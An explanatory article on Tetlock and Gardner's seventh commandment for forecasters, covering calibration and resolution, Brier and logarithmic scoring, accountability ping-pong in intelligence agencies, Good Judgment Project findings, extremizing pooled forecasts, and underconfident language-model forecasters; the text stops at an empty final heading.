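# Balancing underconfidence and overconfidence: Tetlock's seventh commandment for forecasters

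## What the seventh commandment says

*Superforecasting: The Art and Science of Prediction* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, ends with an appendix of "Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters". The seventh is "Strike the right balance between under- and overconfidence, between prudence and decisiveness." It concerns forecasts that give the probability, from 0% to 100%, that a clearly defined event will happen by a set date. Forecasters are overconfident when their probabilities are closer to 0% or 100% than the record of outcomes justifies, and underconfident when their probabilities are too close to the middle or to the base rate (how often events of that kind happen overall). For example, a forecaster is overconfident if events they call 90% likely happen 70% of the time, and underconfident if events they call 70% likely happen 90% of the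 time.

Tetlock came to the subject through a long study of expert prediction. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Tetlock and Gardner's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the simple rule of always predicting more of the same.

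In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, opened a forecasting tournament that ran until 2015. It paid five university groups to predict hundreds of events of the kind analysts face, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains that the groups competed on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won with forecasts from thousands of online volunteers. The project called its top 2% in a given year superforecasters and later placed them in elite teams. Tetlock and Gardner's commandments summarize what the project learned.

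### The text, clause by clause

Good Judgment, the forecasting organisation that Tetlock co-founded, publishes the commandment, which opens with two risks, "rushing to judgment" and "dawdling too long near 'maybe'". A forecaster who rushes might give a probability of 95% when the evidence supports 75%, while one who dawdles might stay at 50% long after the evidence has begun to favour one outcome.

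In the next sentence, Tetlock and Gardner add that forecasters need to take decisive stands, because nobody wants to listen to a waffler, and to qualify those stands, because nobody wants to listen to a blowhard. This advice concerns how plainly to speak, which is separate from how sure to be. A forecaster can state a 55% probability flatly or obscure a 90% probability with phrases like "could well" and "on balance". Prudence and decisiveness also concern when to act, which doesn't depend on the probability alone. A 10% chance of a flood may be ample reason to fill sandbags. Tetlock and Gardner put all of these questions under one heading, but the advice is easier to assess when they are considered separately.

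Under the seventh commandment, long-term accuracy requires good scores on both calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen, so about 70% of a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true. Resolution is how well a forecaster sorts events into groups that happen more often and less often than the base rate. Both are needed because calibration can be easy to achieve without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning, but that forecast doesn't help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

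Tetlock ends the commandment by telling forecasters to get beyond "blame-game ping-pong". They have to reduce both misses (failing to warn of an event that happens) and false alarms (warning of one that does not) as far as "a fickle world permits", not just avoid the most recent mistake.

The fourth and sixth commandments sound much like the seventh but address different problems. The fourth is about how far to move a forecast when news arrives. A forecaster may react to every item in the right proportion and still be overconfident all year because the starting figure was too high. The sixth is about how many degrees of doubt to distinguish, as a good poker player distinguishes a 60/40 bet from a 55/45 one. A forecaster who only ever says 48%, 51% or 53% makes very fine distinctions but may still be badly underconfident.

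### Accountability ping-pong

The ping-pong comparison appeared before the book. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes the US agencies as the ball in a game between critics of their false alarms and critics of their misses. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, critics blamed the agencies for failing to connect pieces of evidence. When the weapons of mass destruction that the agencies had attributed to Iraq turned out not to exist, critics blamed them for making too many connections.

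An agency that has been harshly criticized for missing a threat can lower its threshold for issuing warnings. The extra warnings bring more false alarms, which damage the agency's credibility, so it raises the threshold again and becomes more likely to miss the next threat. Tetlock and Mellers offer this cycle as a hypothesis. They do not show that the shock of 2001 led to the Iraq estimate, though the order of events fits.

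Why moving the bar fails is a matter of arithmetic. Tetlock and Mellers imagine analysts who must tell unstable authoritarian regimes from stable ones when the evidence for the two kinds overlaps. Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose each regime has an evidence score, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for stable regimes and on $d$ for unstable ones. The analyst warns whenever the score exceeds a threshold $c$. The share of unstable regimes missed is then $\Phi(c-d)$ and the share of stable regimes that set off a false alarm is $1-\Phi(c)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 regimes of each kind:

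| Analyst | $d$ | $c$ | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bar | 1 | 0 | 16 | 50 |
| High bar | 1 | 1 | 50 | 16 |
| Better discrimination | 2 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

Blame moves an agency between the top two rows, but the total stays at 66 errors. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, call "don't make the last mistake" the crudest form of organisational learning. Only a larger $d$, from better evidence or better judgment, reduces misses and false alarms together, which is the commandment's aim. No one knows how much real agencies can improve, and Tetlock and Mellers call their own curves speculative. They recommend that agencies put numbers on forecasts, score them, and find out which training and methods raise the scores.

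They also concede that the two errors rarely have equal consequences. Missing a big event usually brings more blame than over-predicting one, and analysts who miss World War III should not expect praise, even if that was their only error. In the 2011 article, they leave elected officials to decide how much weight to give that difference. A vice president may believe that even a 1% chance of missing an enemy's weapons is intolerable and publicly argue for acting on it, but should not press analysts to raise their estimate above 1%.

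Misses and false alarms do not correspond exactly to underconfidence and overconfidence. After a false alarm, lowering an honest 80% estimate to 60% makes an analyst underconfident, but lowering an honest 20% estimate to 5% makes the analyst overconfident that nothing will happen.

### Who rewards the blowhard, and who the waffler

Outside the agencies, the pressure is mostly towards overconfidence. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said the book's main finding was that when political experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea everywhere and often called things certain or impossible, and "foxes", who drew on many ideas and were happy to say "maybe". The foxes did modestly better than chance, while the hedgehogs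 did worse than chance.

Yet hedgehogs got more airtime. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* includes the book's finding that the more famous an expert was, the less accurate. Tetlock and Gardner explain that editors look for tight, clear stories, which hedgehogs provide. In the interview, Tetlock asked listeners to picture a producer choosing between a guest who is sure that a fundamentalist coup is coming in Saudi Arabia and one who lists the forces on each side and concludes that the status quo will probably last. The producer would presumably choose the first. Causation may also run the other way, as Tetlock allowed in the 2005 book, since overconfident experts may be keener to seek attention. The experts did worst on long-range forecasts, often five years or more ahead, so their record is weaker evidence about forecasts of next month's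 election.

Intelligence analysts have the opposite incentive. If overseers will punish them for unpredictable outcomes, Tetlock and Mellers argue, it is rational to write estimates that nobody can prove wrong. In their invented example of a typical estimate, North Korea will "quite likely" carry on as before, while its succession raises "the possibility of sharp policy shifts" in either direction. That would fit both an attack on Seoul and Chinese-style economic reform. The CIA director George Tenet's "slam dunk" assurance about Iraq's weapons was notorious partly because such falsifiable claims were rare. A reader may take "could" to mean 20% or 80%, and nobody can score it as either, so this kind of vagueness is different from underconfidence, though easy to mistake for it.

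### "Fifty-fifty" at Abbottabad

Giving numbers doesn't end the habit by itself. In spring 2011, CIA analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and, unusually, they gave the president percentages. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reconstructs the discussion from published accounts. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people in the room said about 80%, and a few said 40% or 30%. Barack Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and said the odds were fifty-fifty.

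Friedman and Zeckhauser think he had better information than that. If one urn has 40% red marbles and another has 80%, and you can't tell which is which, the chance of drawing red is the average, 60%. Anyone who gives a lower figure is treating the 40% urn as more likely. The same reasoning applies to advisers who have seen the same evidence. If their estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% were equally credible, the combined estimate would be the average, 69%. But the lowest was less credible because it came from a "red team" told to look for weaknesses in the case, which is a reason to go higher than 69%.

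Friedman and Zeckhauser think two familiar habits pull estimates towards the middle. People default to fifty-fifty when a question is complicated, and they give more cautious probabilities when they fear disappointment. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that caution should affect how people weigh the outcomes of a raid, but not their estimate of the chance that bin Laden is in the house.

Overcorrection for a past error also played a part. Morell had worked on the mistaken Iraq weapons estimate, and in a radio interview, WUSF's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), Jeffrey Friedman said Morell told Obama outright that he was lowballing his 60% because of that experience. Friedman's article with Zeckhauser is more charitable, suggesting that Morell's scepticism might have been either undue influence from an unrelated case or a useful check on natural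 overconfidence.

In Obama's defence, he may have been speaking loosely, as Tetlock and Gardner grant, and he later called it "a 55-45 situation" on television. He also ordered the raid. The journalist Mark Bowden, who interviewed him, says in Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Myths And Facts About The Osama Bin Laden Raid* (2012) that Obama decided early on that if he was going to go, he would go on the basis of fifty-fifty. So he acted decisively even though he put the probability near the middle. The lower estimate made no difference to the decision, since a raid worth ordering at 50% is also worth ordering at 69%. It would have mattered if the risks had justified a raid only at odds above 60%. Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't show which number was better, because one outcome is compatible with both.

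### Is the advice empty?

A reader on LessWrong, an online forum, called the appendix "exceedingly useless". The reader complained that most of the commandments advise finding the right balance between two extremes but give too little context to work out where that balance is. This is a good objection to the seventh, because nobody sets out to be a waffler or a blowhard, and people who don't know which they are learn little from being told to avoid both.

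Good Judgment describes the commandments as "experimentally demonstrated" to improve accuracy. The book reports, in a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, that a tutorial covering the concepts behind them improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a tournament year and took about an hour to read. That figure is for the tutorial as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from advice about balancing confidence.

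Tetlock and Gardner's answer is in the tenth commandment, which compares forecasting to riding a bicycle. People learn to ride by doing it, with clear feedback on whether they are rolling along or crashing, rather than by reading a physics textbook. Likewise, reading the news and stating probabilities does not count as practice. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that forecasters have to score their predictions to know how wrong they were. An eleventh commandment adds that no rule is binding, because no two cases are exactly alike.

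The seventh commandment gives forecasters a way to find the balance between underconfidence and overconfidence, but doesn't specify where it lies. A forecaster whose 90% calls come true 70% of the time should make less extreme forecasts, and one whose 70% calls come true 90% of the time should make more extreme ones. Neither needs a general theory of where the balance lies. The method requires a supply of similar questions that resolve soon, which many important questions lack. Tetlock and Mellers observe that intelligence officers get repeated chances to learn how to direct drone strikes, but not to learn how a third-generation succession in North Korea will turn out.

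## Calibration and resolution: what hedging and overcommitment cost

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because existing scoring systems for weather forecasts tempted forecasters into "playing the system", or forecasting whatever would score well instead of what they expected. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

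The IARPA tournament used Brier's original version, which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so scores run from 0 to 2. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the same 90% forecast a score of 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The examples below use the 0-to-1 scale, so their scores are half what they would be in the tournament.

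The squaring keeps forecasters honest. Suppose an event has an 80% chance. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who said 80% would average 0.32 and one who said 100% would average 0.20, so exaggeration would pay. With squared distances the honest forecaster averages 0.16 and the exaggerator 0.20. In general, if the true chance is $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected score is

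$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2 = p(1-p)+(f-p)^2.$$

Forecasters can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when they state the true chance. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

### One hundred questions, four forecasters

Mellers and colleagues give the standard way of splitting the score in a note to their paper:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac1N\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar o_k)^2-\frac1N\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2+\bar o(1-\bar o)$$

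Here a forecaster has made $N$ forecasts, $n_k$ of which gave the same probability $f_k$. Events in that group happened with frequency $\bar o_k$, and events across all the questions happened with frequency $\bar o$, the base rate. The first term is calibration error, the second is resolution, and the third is variability, which depends on the questions and is the same for everyone who answers them.

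In a hypothetical example, four forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the answer to 30 of them is yes. Variability is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Forecaster A says 30% every time. B sorts the questions into a group of 40, of which 24 have the answer yes, and a group of 60, of which 6 do. B says 60% for each question in the first group and 10% for each in the second. C and D sort the questions as B does, but their probabilities for the two groups differ from B's.

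| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| B | 60% and 10% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.150 |
| C | 45% and 20% | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.165 |
| D | 90% and 0% | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.192 |

Like the town's daily 30% rain forecast, A is perfectly calibrated but no use. In Brier's own example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and a constant 30% forecast scored 0.42 on his scale, twice A's 0.21. He treated 0.42 as the best score available to someone who can't tell one occasion from another. The real forecaster in his example scored 0.19.

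B's score of 0.15 is good only in comparison with 0.21. If one event in ten had come true, a constant 10% forecast would have scored 0.09, and 0.15 would be poor. In *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), the mathematician Niall MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events happened at different rates.

### Timid labels and failures to sort

C hedges and D overcommits, and both mistakes worsen their scores only through calibration error. The Good Judgment Project's training covered both mistakes, which Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) call "the twin risks of overconfidence and excess caution" in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. D's calibration error is larger here because D's 90% is 30 points too high, whereas C's worst error is 15 points. An equally large hedge would have added as much error.

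Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers an easier way to read the split between calibration and resolution. It replaces each probability a forecaster gave with the frequency at which those events happened, then scores the result. The improvement in score is the calibration error, and the recalibrated forecasts' lead over a constant base-rate forecast is the resolution. Recalibrating C or D turns either of them into B, improving C's score by 0.015 and D's by 0.042. A gains nothing because A's forecasts already match the frequency.

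Two forecasters can both say 45% for different reasons. C says it about questions that come true 60% of the time, and can already separate likely questions from unlikely ones. Another forecaster might say it about questions that do come true 45% of the time, because they can't tell which are likely. Forecasters can find out which case applies to them by counting how many of their 45% calls came true. C only needs to give higher numbers for that group. The other forecaster needs better evidence or a better method, and bolder numbers would do harm. For example, if A took the advice to stop dawdling and said 10% for everything, A's score would worsen from 0.21 to 0.25. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert likewise say that statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but can't improve resolution.

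The correction requires a track record. Brier had a record of 85 rain forecasts. It rained more often when the forecast probability was higher, but not at the stated rates, so he advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

Mellers and colleagues describe calibration as "appropriate humility" and resolution as "appropriate decisiveness". The labels are memorable and match the commandment's wording, but they fit the arithmetic loosely. C is humbler than B but has worse calibration, so more humility isn't always appropriate. The second label is more misleading. A forecaster who sorts likely events from unlikely ones well has good reason to sound decisive, but sounding decisive doesn't improve resolution, which doesn't depend on the probabilities assigned to the groups. D sounds far more decisive than C, yet their resolution is identical. If B reversed the forecasts, giving 10% to the likely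 group and 60% to the unlikely one, resolution would still be 0.06, but calibration error would rise to 0.25.

If two forecasters have the same Brier score on the same questions, neither can be better at both calibration and resolution, as Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. This follows from subtraction, since variability is fixed and a lead on one part has to be cancelled by a deficit on the other. Merkle and Hartman take it as a sign of how hard it is to be good at both. That seems too strong, because the arithmetic doesn't mean that a forecaster must give up calibration to gain resolution. B, for example, has more resolution than A and equally good calibration.

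The split is harder to measure than the example suggests. Real forecasters use many different probabilities, so an analyst has to group them, and the choice of groups affects the result. If every forecast is its own group, each group's frequency is 0 or 1, so resolution reaches its maximum of 0.21 for any forecaster and the whole Brier score counts as calibration error. Merkle and Hartman add that the base rate means little when a tournament mixes elections, epidemics and stock prices, because it depends partly on which answer the question-writer happened to list first.

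Even a meaningful base rate can be too easy a benchmark. Siegert tested forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score similar to the Brier score but designed for continuous quantities. The forecasts' resolution was 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run average. It was 0.043 degrees when measured against a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature, which captured some of the warming trend.

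### What a scoring rule charges for each mistake

The Brier score penalizes hedging and overcommitment equally when they miss the true probability by the same amount. If the true chance is 80%, forecasting 60% adds 0.04 to the expected score, and so does forecasting 100%. Other proper scoring rules penalize the two errors differently.

The main alternative, the logarithmic score, gives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. If the true chance is 80%, saying 60% instead adds about 0.09 to the expected penalty, and saying 99% adds about 0.43. Saying 100% makes the expected penalty infinite, because one time in five the forecaster will have assigned zero probability to what happened. MacKay notes that some people consider this a defect, but thinks it is accurate in some circumstances, such as when a gambler stakes everything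 on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. Tetlock and Gardner make a similar point in the sixth commandment about George Tenet's "slam dunk", which implies a willingness to offer infinite odds.

The ranking of the four forecasters depends on the scoring rule. By the logarithmic score, B gets 0.46, C 0.50 and A 0.61, while D's penalty is infinite because 6 of the 60 events that D called impossible happened. Even if D had said 1% instead of 0%, D would have scored 0.68 and finished behind A, who did no sorting. By the Brier score, D beats A comfortably. Mellers and colleagues found that their main results held under both rules and under a third, the spherical score, which is the most lenient of the three towards extreme overconfidence.

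The tournament's rules also penalized delay. Merkle and Hartman explain that IARPA scored each question every day it was open and averaged the daily scores. If a question stays open for 100 days and resolves "yes", a forecaster who waits at 50% for 50 days and then moves to 90% scores 0.13, while one who moves after 10 days scores 0.034. If the answer is "no", the early mover scores 0.754 and the late one 0.53. Moving early gives a better expected score only if the true chance of "yes" is above 70%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Below 70%, moving early is the rush to judgment that the commandment warns against.

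All these penalties are averages, and overcommitment often looks good over a few questions. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 100% has a four-in-five chance of scoring better than one who says 80%. After five such questions, the exaggerator is still ahead about a third of the time, and after ten, about one time in nine. A hedger who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

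Prizes can also give forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities, even under a proper scoring rule. MacKay's mathematics department at York runs prediction tournaments for football championships, and he warns against giving the whole prize to the winner. Players in second or third place near the end would have a reason to exaggerate and hope for luck, while the leader would have a reason to be more cautious. In the first tournament, MacKay was ahead with a few games to go, so he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. These turned out to be almost identical to the bookmakers' probabilities, which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along. The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers regardless of accuracy, but it published leader boards of the top 10% in each condition, which may have created some of the same temptation.

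### Trading errors and reducing both

A warning is either issued or not, so anyone who bases warnings on B's forecasts has to choose a threshold. If they warn only about the 60% group, 24 of the 40 warnings are right, 16 are false alarms, and 6 events in the other group happen without a warning. If they lower the threshold below 10%, they warn about everything, which reduces the misses to zero but raises the false alarms to 70. This trade-off between misses and false alarms is behind accountability ping-pong.

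Now suppose B learns to recognise 10 of the 16 false alarms as non-events and moves them to the low group. The high group shrinks to 30 questions, of which 24 come true, and the low group grows to 70, of which 6 come true. Warning about the high group now produces 6 false alarms and still 6 misses. Resolution rises from 0.06 to about 0.107, and the Brier score falls from 0.15 to about 0.103.

B's honest forecasts also become more extreme, at 80% and about 9%. D's were more extreme still, but D had no better information than B. More extreme forecasts are worth having when they come from better sorting, but a reader needs to see the outcomes to tell whether they do.

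### How likely is likely enough to act?

Better sorting takes time, and meanwhile someone has to set the threshold. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a miss, each compared with making the right call. If the event has probability $p$, acting costs $(1-p)F$ on average and not acting costs $pM$. Acting is cheaper when $pM>(1-p)F$, which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, so it is reasonable to act decisively on a 6% chance. Tetlock and Mellers's vice president, who would act on a 1% chance, was in effect treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

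Weather forecasters usually state the rule in terms of protection. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* gives the best threshold as the cost of protecting divided by the loss that protection would prevent. This is the same rule, because needless protection wastes the cost of protecting, and a miss costs the preventable loss minus the protection cost saved.

Doctors can work backwards from a patient's choices to find how he weighs a missed disease against an unnecessary procedure. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, which implies that he treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. For breast samples, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* covers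 thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a case to an expert or for further tests. At 5%, a missed malignancy counts about 19 times as much as a needless referral, and at 30% only about 2.3 times.

The threshold also determines whether C's hedging or D's overcommitment does any damage. Here is what three clients would lose over the 100 questions if each took the forecasts at face value and followed the rule, with a false alarm costing 1:

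| Cost of a miss | Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 22 | 30 | 22 |
| 3 | 25% | 70 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| 19 | 5% | 70 | 70 | 70 | 130 |

With a threshold of 50%, the client never acts on C's 45%, so B's useful sorting is wasted. D's exaggeration does this client no harm. With a threshold of 5%, C's hedging does no harm, but the client ignores 60 questions because of D's 0%, and 6 of them end in damaging misses. In the middle row, only the sorting matters. A wrong number does damage when it falls on the wrong side of somebody's threshold. Forecasters seldom know the thresholds of everyone who will use their work, so shading a forecast to protect one client can mislead another.

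*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain what the scores measure. Up to a constant, the Brier score is the average loss of clients whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The logarithmic score gives more weight to clients with thresholds near 0% or 100%, which is why it penalizes D so heavily. Some medical statisticians object that the Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues accept the point and propose averaging only over the plausible range, such as 5% to 20% for a decision about a biopsy.

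## Do forecasters claim too much or too little?

Individual forecasters in the Good Judgment Project claimed slightly too much. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. They measured confidence as the probability each person gave to the outcome they thought most likely. Average confidence was 65.4%, but the favoured outcome happened 63.3% of the time, so the volunteers were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points.

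Earlier research had found larger gaps. A review of past studies found an average gap of 9 points. The political experts in Tetlock's 2005 book were 12 points overconfident overall. They were more than 20 points overconfident on long-range questions in their own fields, but only about 3 points on short-range questions outside their fields. The volunteers' questions were also short-range, so the kind of question may explain much of their advantage over the experts.

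The volunteers did worst when they were certain. They gave a probability of 100% in 7.8% of their forecasts, and those came true 84% of the time, less often than forecasts of 95%, which came true 90% of the time. Mellers and colleagues found that in the first two years, 100% forecasts were right about 70% of the time if made in the first fifth of the time a question was open, and about 90% if made in the last fifth. They attributed the problem to a lack of updating. The average participant made fewer than two forecasts per question, so a rash early answer often stood, and counted against the forecaster, until the question closed. Saying 100% instead of 70% about events that happen 70% of the time worsens the average Brier score by 0.09 per question.

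Forecasters overrated their chance of being right even though they underrated their expertise relative to their peers. In the second year, they rated their expertise on each question from 1 to 5, compared with the other people answering it. Accurate ratings would have averaged 3, but theirs averaged 2.44. Those who claimed more expertise were not reliably better or worse calibrated.

### What an hour of training changed

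The project assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and either gave them an hour of training or didn't. Moore and colleagues report these averages:

| Condition | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

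Training roughly halved the overconfidence of people working alone, mostly by lowering their confidence. The effect of training lasted the whole forecasting year, about nine months. Teamwork mainly made people right more often. The evidence that teamwork alone reduces overconfidence is weak, because the overconfidence of untrained teams (2.8 points) was not significantly different from that of untrained individuals (4.3 points).

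Experience improved calibration less than the tenth commandment suggests. People with three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as people with one, although all of them saw their scores regularly. Moore and colleagues speculate that forecasters learned from experience but forgot their training, and that the two effects cancelled out. Another possibility is that people who start within a few points of perfect calibration have little left to learn.

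These experiments are the best support for Good Judgment's statement that the commandments are "experimentally demonstrated" to improve accuracy, but they tested several elements of training together. The training encouraged people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for biases, including overconfidence and excess caution. Trainees also practiced judging their own confidence by taking a quiz in which they said how sure they were of each answer and then learned how often they had been right. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they can say little about which parts helped.

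In the first year, some volunteers received a different module that taught them to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. Mellers and colleagues found that it improved Brier scores, though by less than the probability training did. According to Moore and colleagues, it had no effect on calibration or overconfidence. So something specific to the probability module probably improved calibration, but it could have been the warning, the base rates, the averaging or the quiz. Neither paper tests the seventh commandment's advice separately.

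### Bolder and better calibrated

Superforecasters were better calibrated than trained members of ordinary teams, but Mellers and colleagues attribute their accuracy in large part to better resolution. Superforecasters also revised their forecasts far more often, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question.

A later study, *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 members of the public on 108 questions and found that the superforecasters were both better calibrated and bolder. The public's probabilities were off by an average of 6.8 points and the superforecasters' by 1.4. When members of the public put an outcome near zero, it happened 6.5% of the time. Superforecasters gave an average of 74% to outcomes that happened and 12% to outcomes that didn't, compared with 68% and 16% for the public. Good Judgment published the study and sells superforecasters'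 predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the pattern matches the tournament's. Superforecasters could give more extreme probabilities and stay well calibrated because they were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

The tournament's results may not carry over to other kinds of question. IARPA left out events that it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. People tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, so the same volunteers might have been less overconfident, or even underconfident, about events that were nearly certain. The questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and volunteers got prompt, unambiguous feedback, so we can't tell from the tournament how they would have done on questions that take decades to resolve.

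### Cautious analysts

Professional analysts can also claim too little. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Their calibration was good too, and the errors in it came mainly from underconfidence. They seldom gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, and they usually favored the right outcome but gave it too low a probability.

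The analysts were more underconfident on forecasts that mattered more for policy, as one would expect if they feared blame for a confident mistake, though the study doesn't establish why they were cautious. They were also more underconfident on harder forecasts, the reverse of the usual pattern. A general warning against overconfidence would have been bad advice for them. Mandel and Barnes removed much of the underconfidence by adjusting the forecasts statistically.

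### Why averages are too timid

A group's average forecast can be underconfident even if every member is perfectly calibrated. Suppose three people start at 50% on whether a government will fall. One studies its budget, another talks to rebel legislators, and the third sees a private poll. Each finds evidence that justifies moving to 70%, and the three pieces of evidence are independent.

In odds, each person has moved from 1:1 to 7:3, so each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone who had all three would multiply by 7/3 three times:

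$$\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^3\approx 12.7,$$

which is a probability of about 93%. The average of the three forecasts is still 70%. Nobody has made a mistake, but averaging counts the evidence as if there were only one piece of it.

Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast $p$ away from 50%:

$$\hat p=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

This is the same as raising the odds to the power $a$. When $a$ is 1, the forecast doesn't change, and larger values push it towards 0% or 100%. With $p=0.7$ and $a=3$, the formula gives the 93% that the three people's evidence supports.

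The right value of $a$ depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If all three had read the same newspaper article, 70% would be correct, and extremizing to 93% would add about 0.05 to the expected Brier score. The advisers who discussed Abbottabad had largely seen the same evidence, so they were closer to this case.

Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014) add a second reason in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, so if the evidence justifies 95%, a careless forecaster can be too high by at most 5 points but too low by as many as 95. Random errors therefore pull the average towards 50%. Taking the median, the middle forecast when all are ranked, largely avoids this problem, but it still doesn't add up separate pieces of evidence.

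The Good Judgment Project's best method for combining forecasts extremized the result, gave some forecasters more weight than others, and discounted old forecasts. Although the volunteers were individually overconfident, averaging can turn a set of slightly overconfident forecasts into an underconfident one. Whoever combines the forecasts should make the correction, because any of the three people who raised their own forecast to 93% would be claiming evidence they didn't have.

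### Language models that hedge

The investment firm Bridgewater used the same correction on language models. In the system described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), several copies of a model search the news separately and each produce a probability. Another copy looks into their disagreements, and a formula then extremizes the result. The researchers found that the models' forecasts were too close to 50%, often about 60% when 85% would have been right. They suspect this comes from the training stage in which developers adjust a model according to human ratings of its answers.

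One of their examples is a question about whether César Cielo's 50-metre freestyle world record would survive another month. The model, OpenAI's o3, noted that the record had lasted 14 years, which implied a chance of more than 99% that it would survive any given week. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Some caution was reasonable because the month included the Paris Olympics. Another example is weaker. The model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise, and the index had risen in about 61% of past months. The index did rise, but that doesn't show that the model was hedging when it said 60%.

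The scores are better evidence than the examples. On a set of questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasting by language models, a single run of the system scored 0.1182 and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140. Extremizing the average improved the score to 0.1076, a bigger gain than averaging had produced. The value of $a$ was $\sqrt3$, about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81%. It came from earlier theoretical work, so it wasn't tuned to these questions. The gain shows that the pooled forecast was underconfident, but part of the underconfidence may have come from averaging runs that had found different information.

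The superforecasters' pooled forecasts on ForecastBench also improved with extremizing, and the best value of $a$ was 1.72. The researchers found that value after the outcomes were known, so it probably overstates how much extremizing helps. These forecasts were medians, which largely avoid the distortion at the ends of the scale, so extremizing more likely helped because the superforecasters had different evidence or because each was a little too cautious.

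### Language models that overclaim

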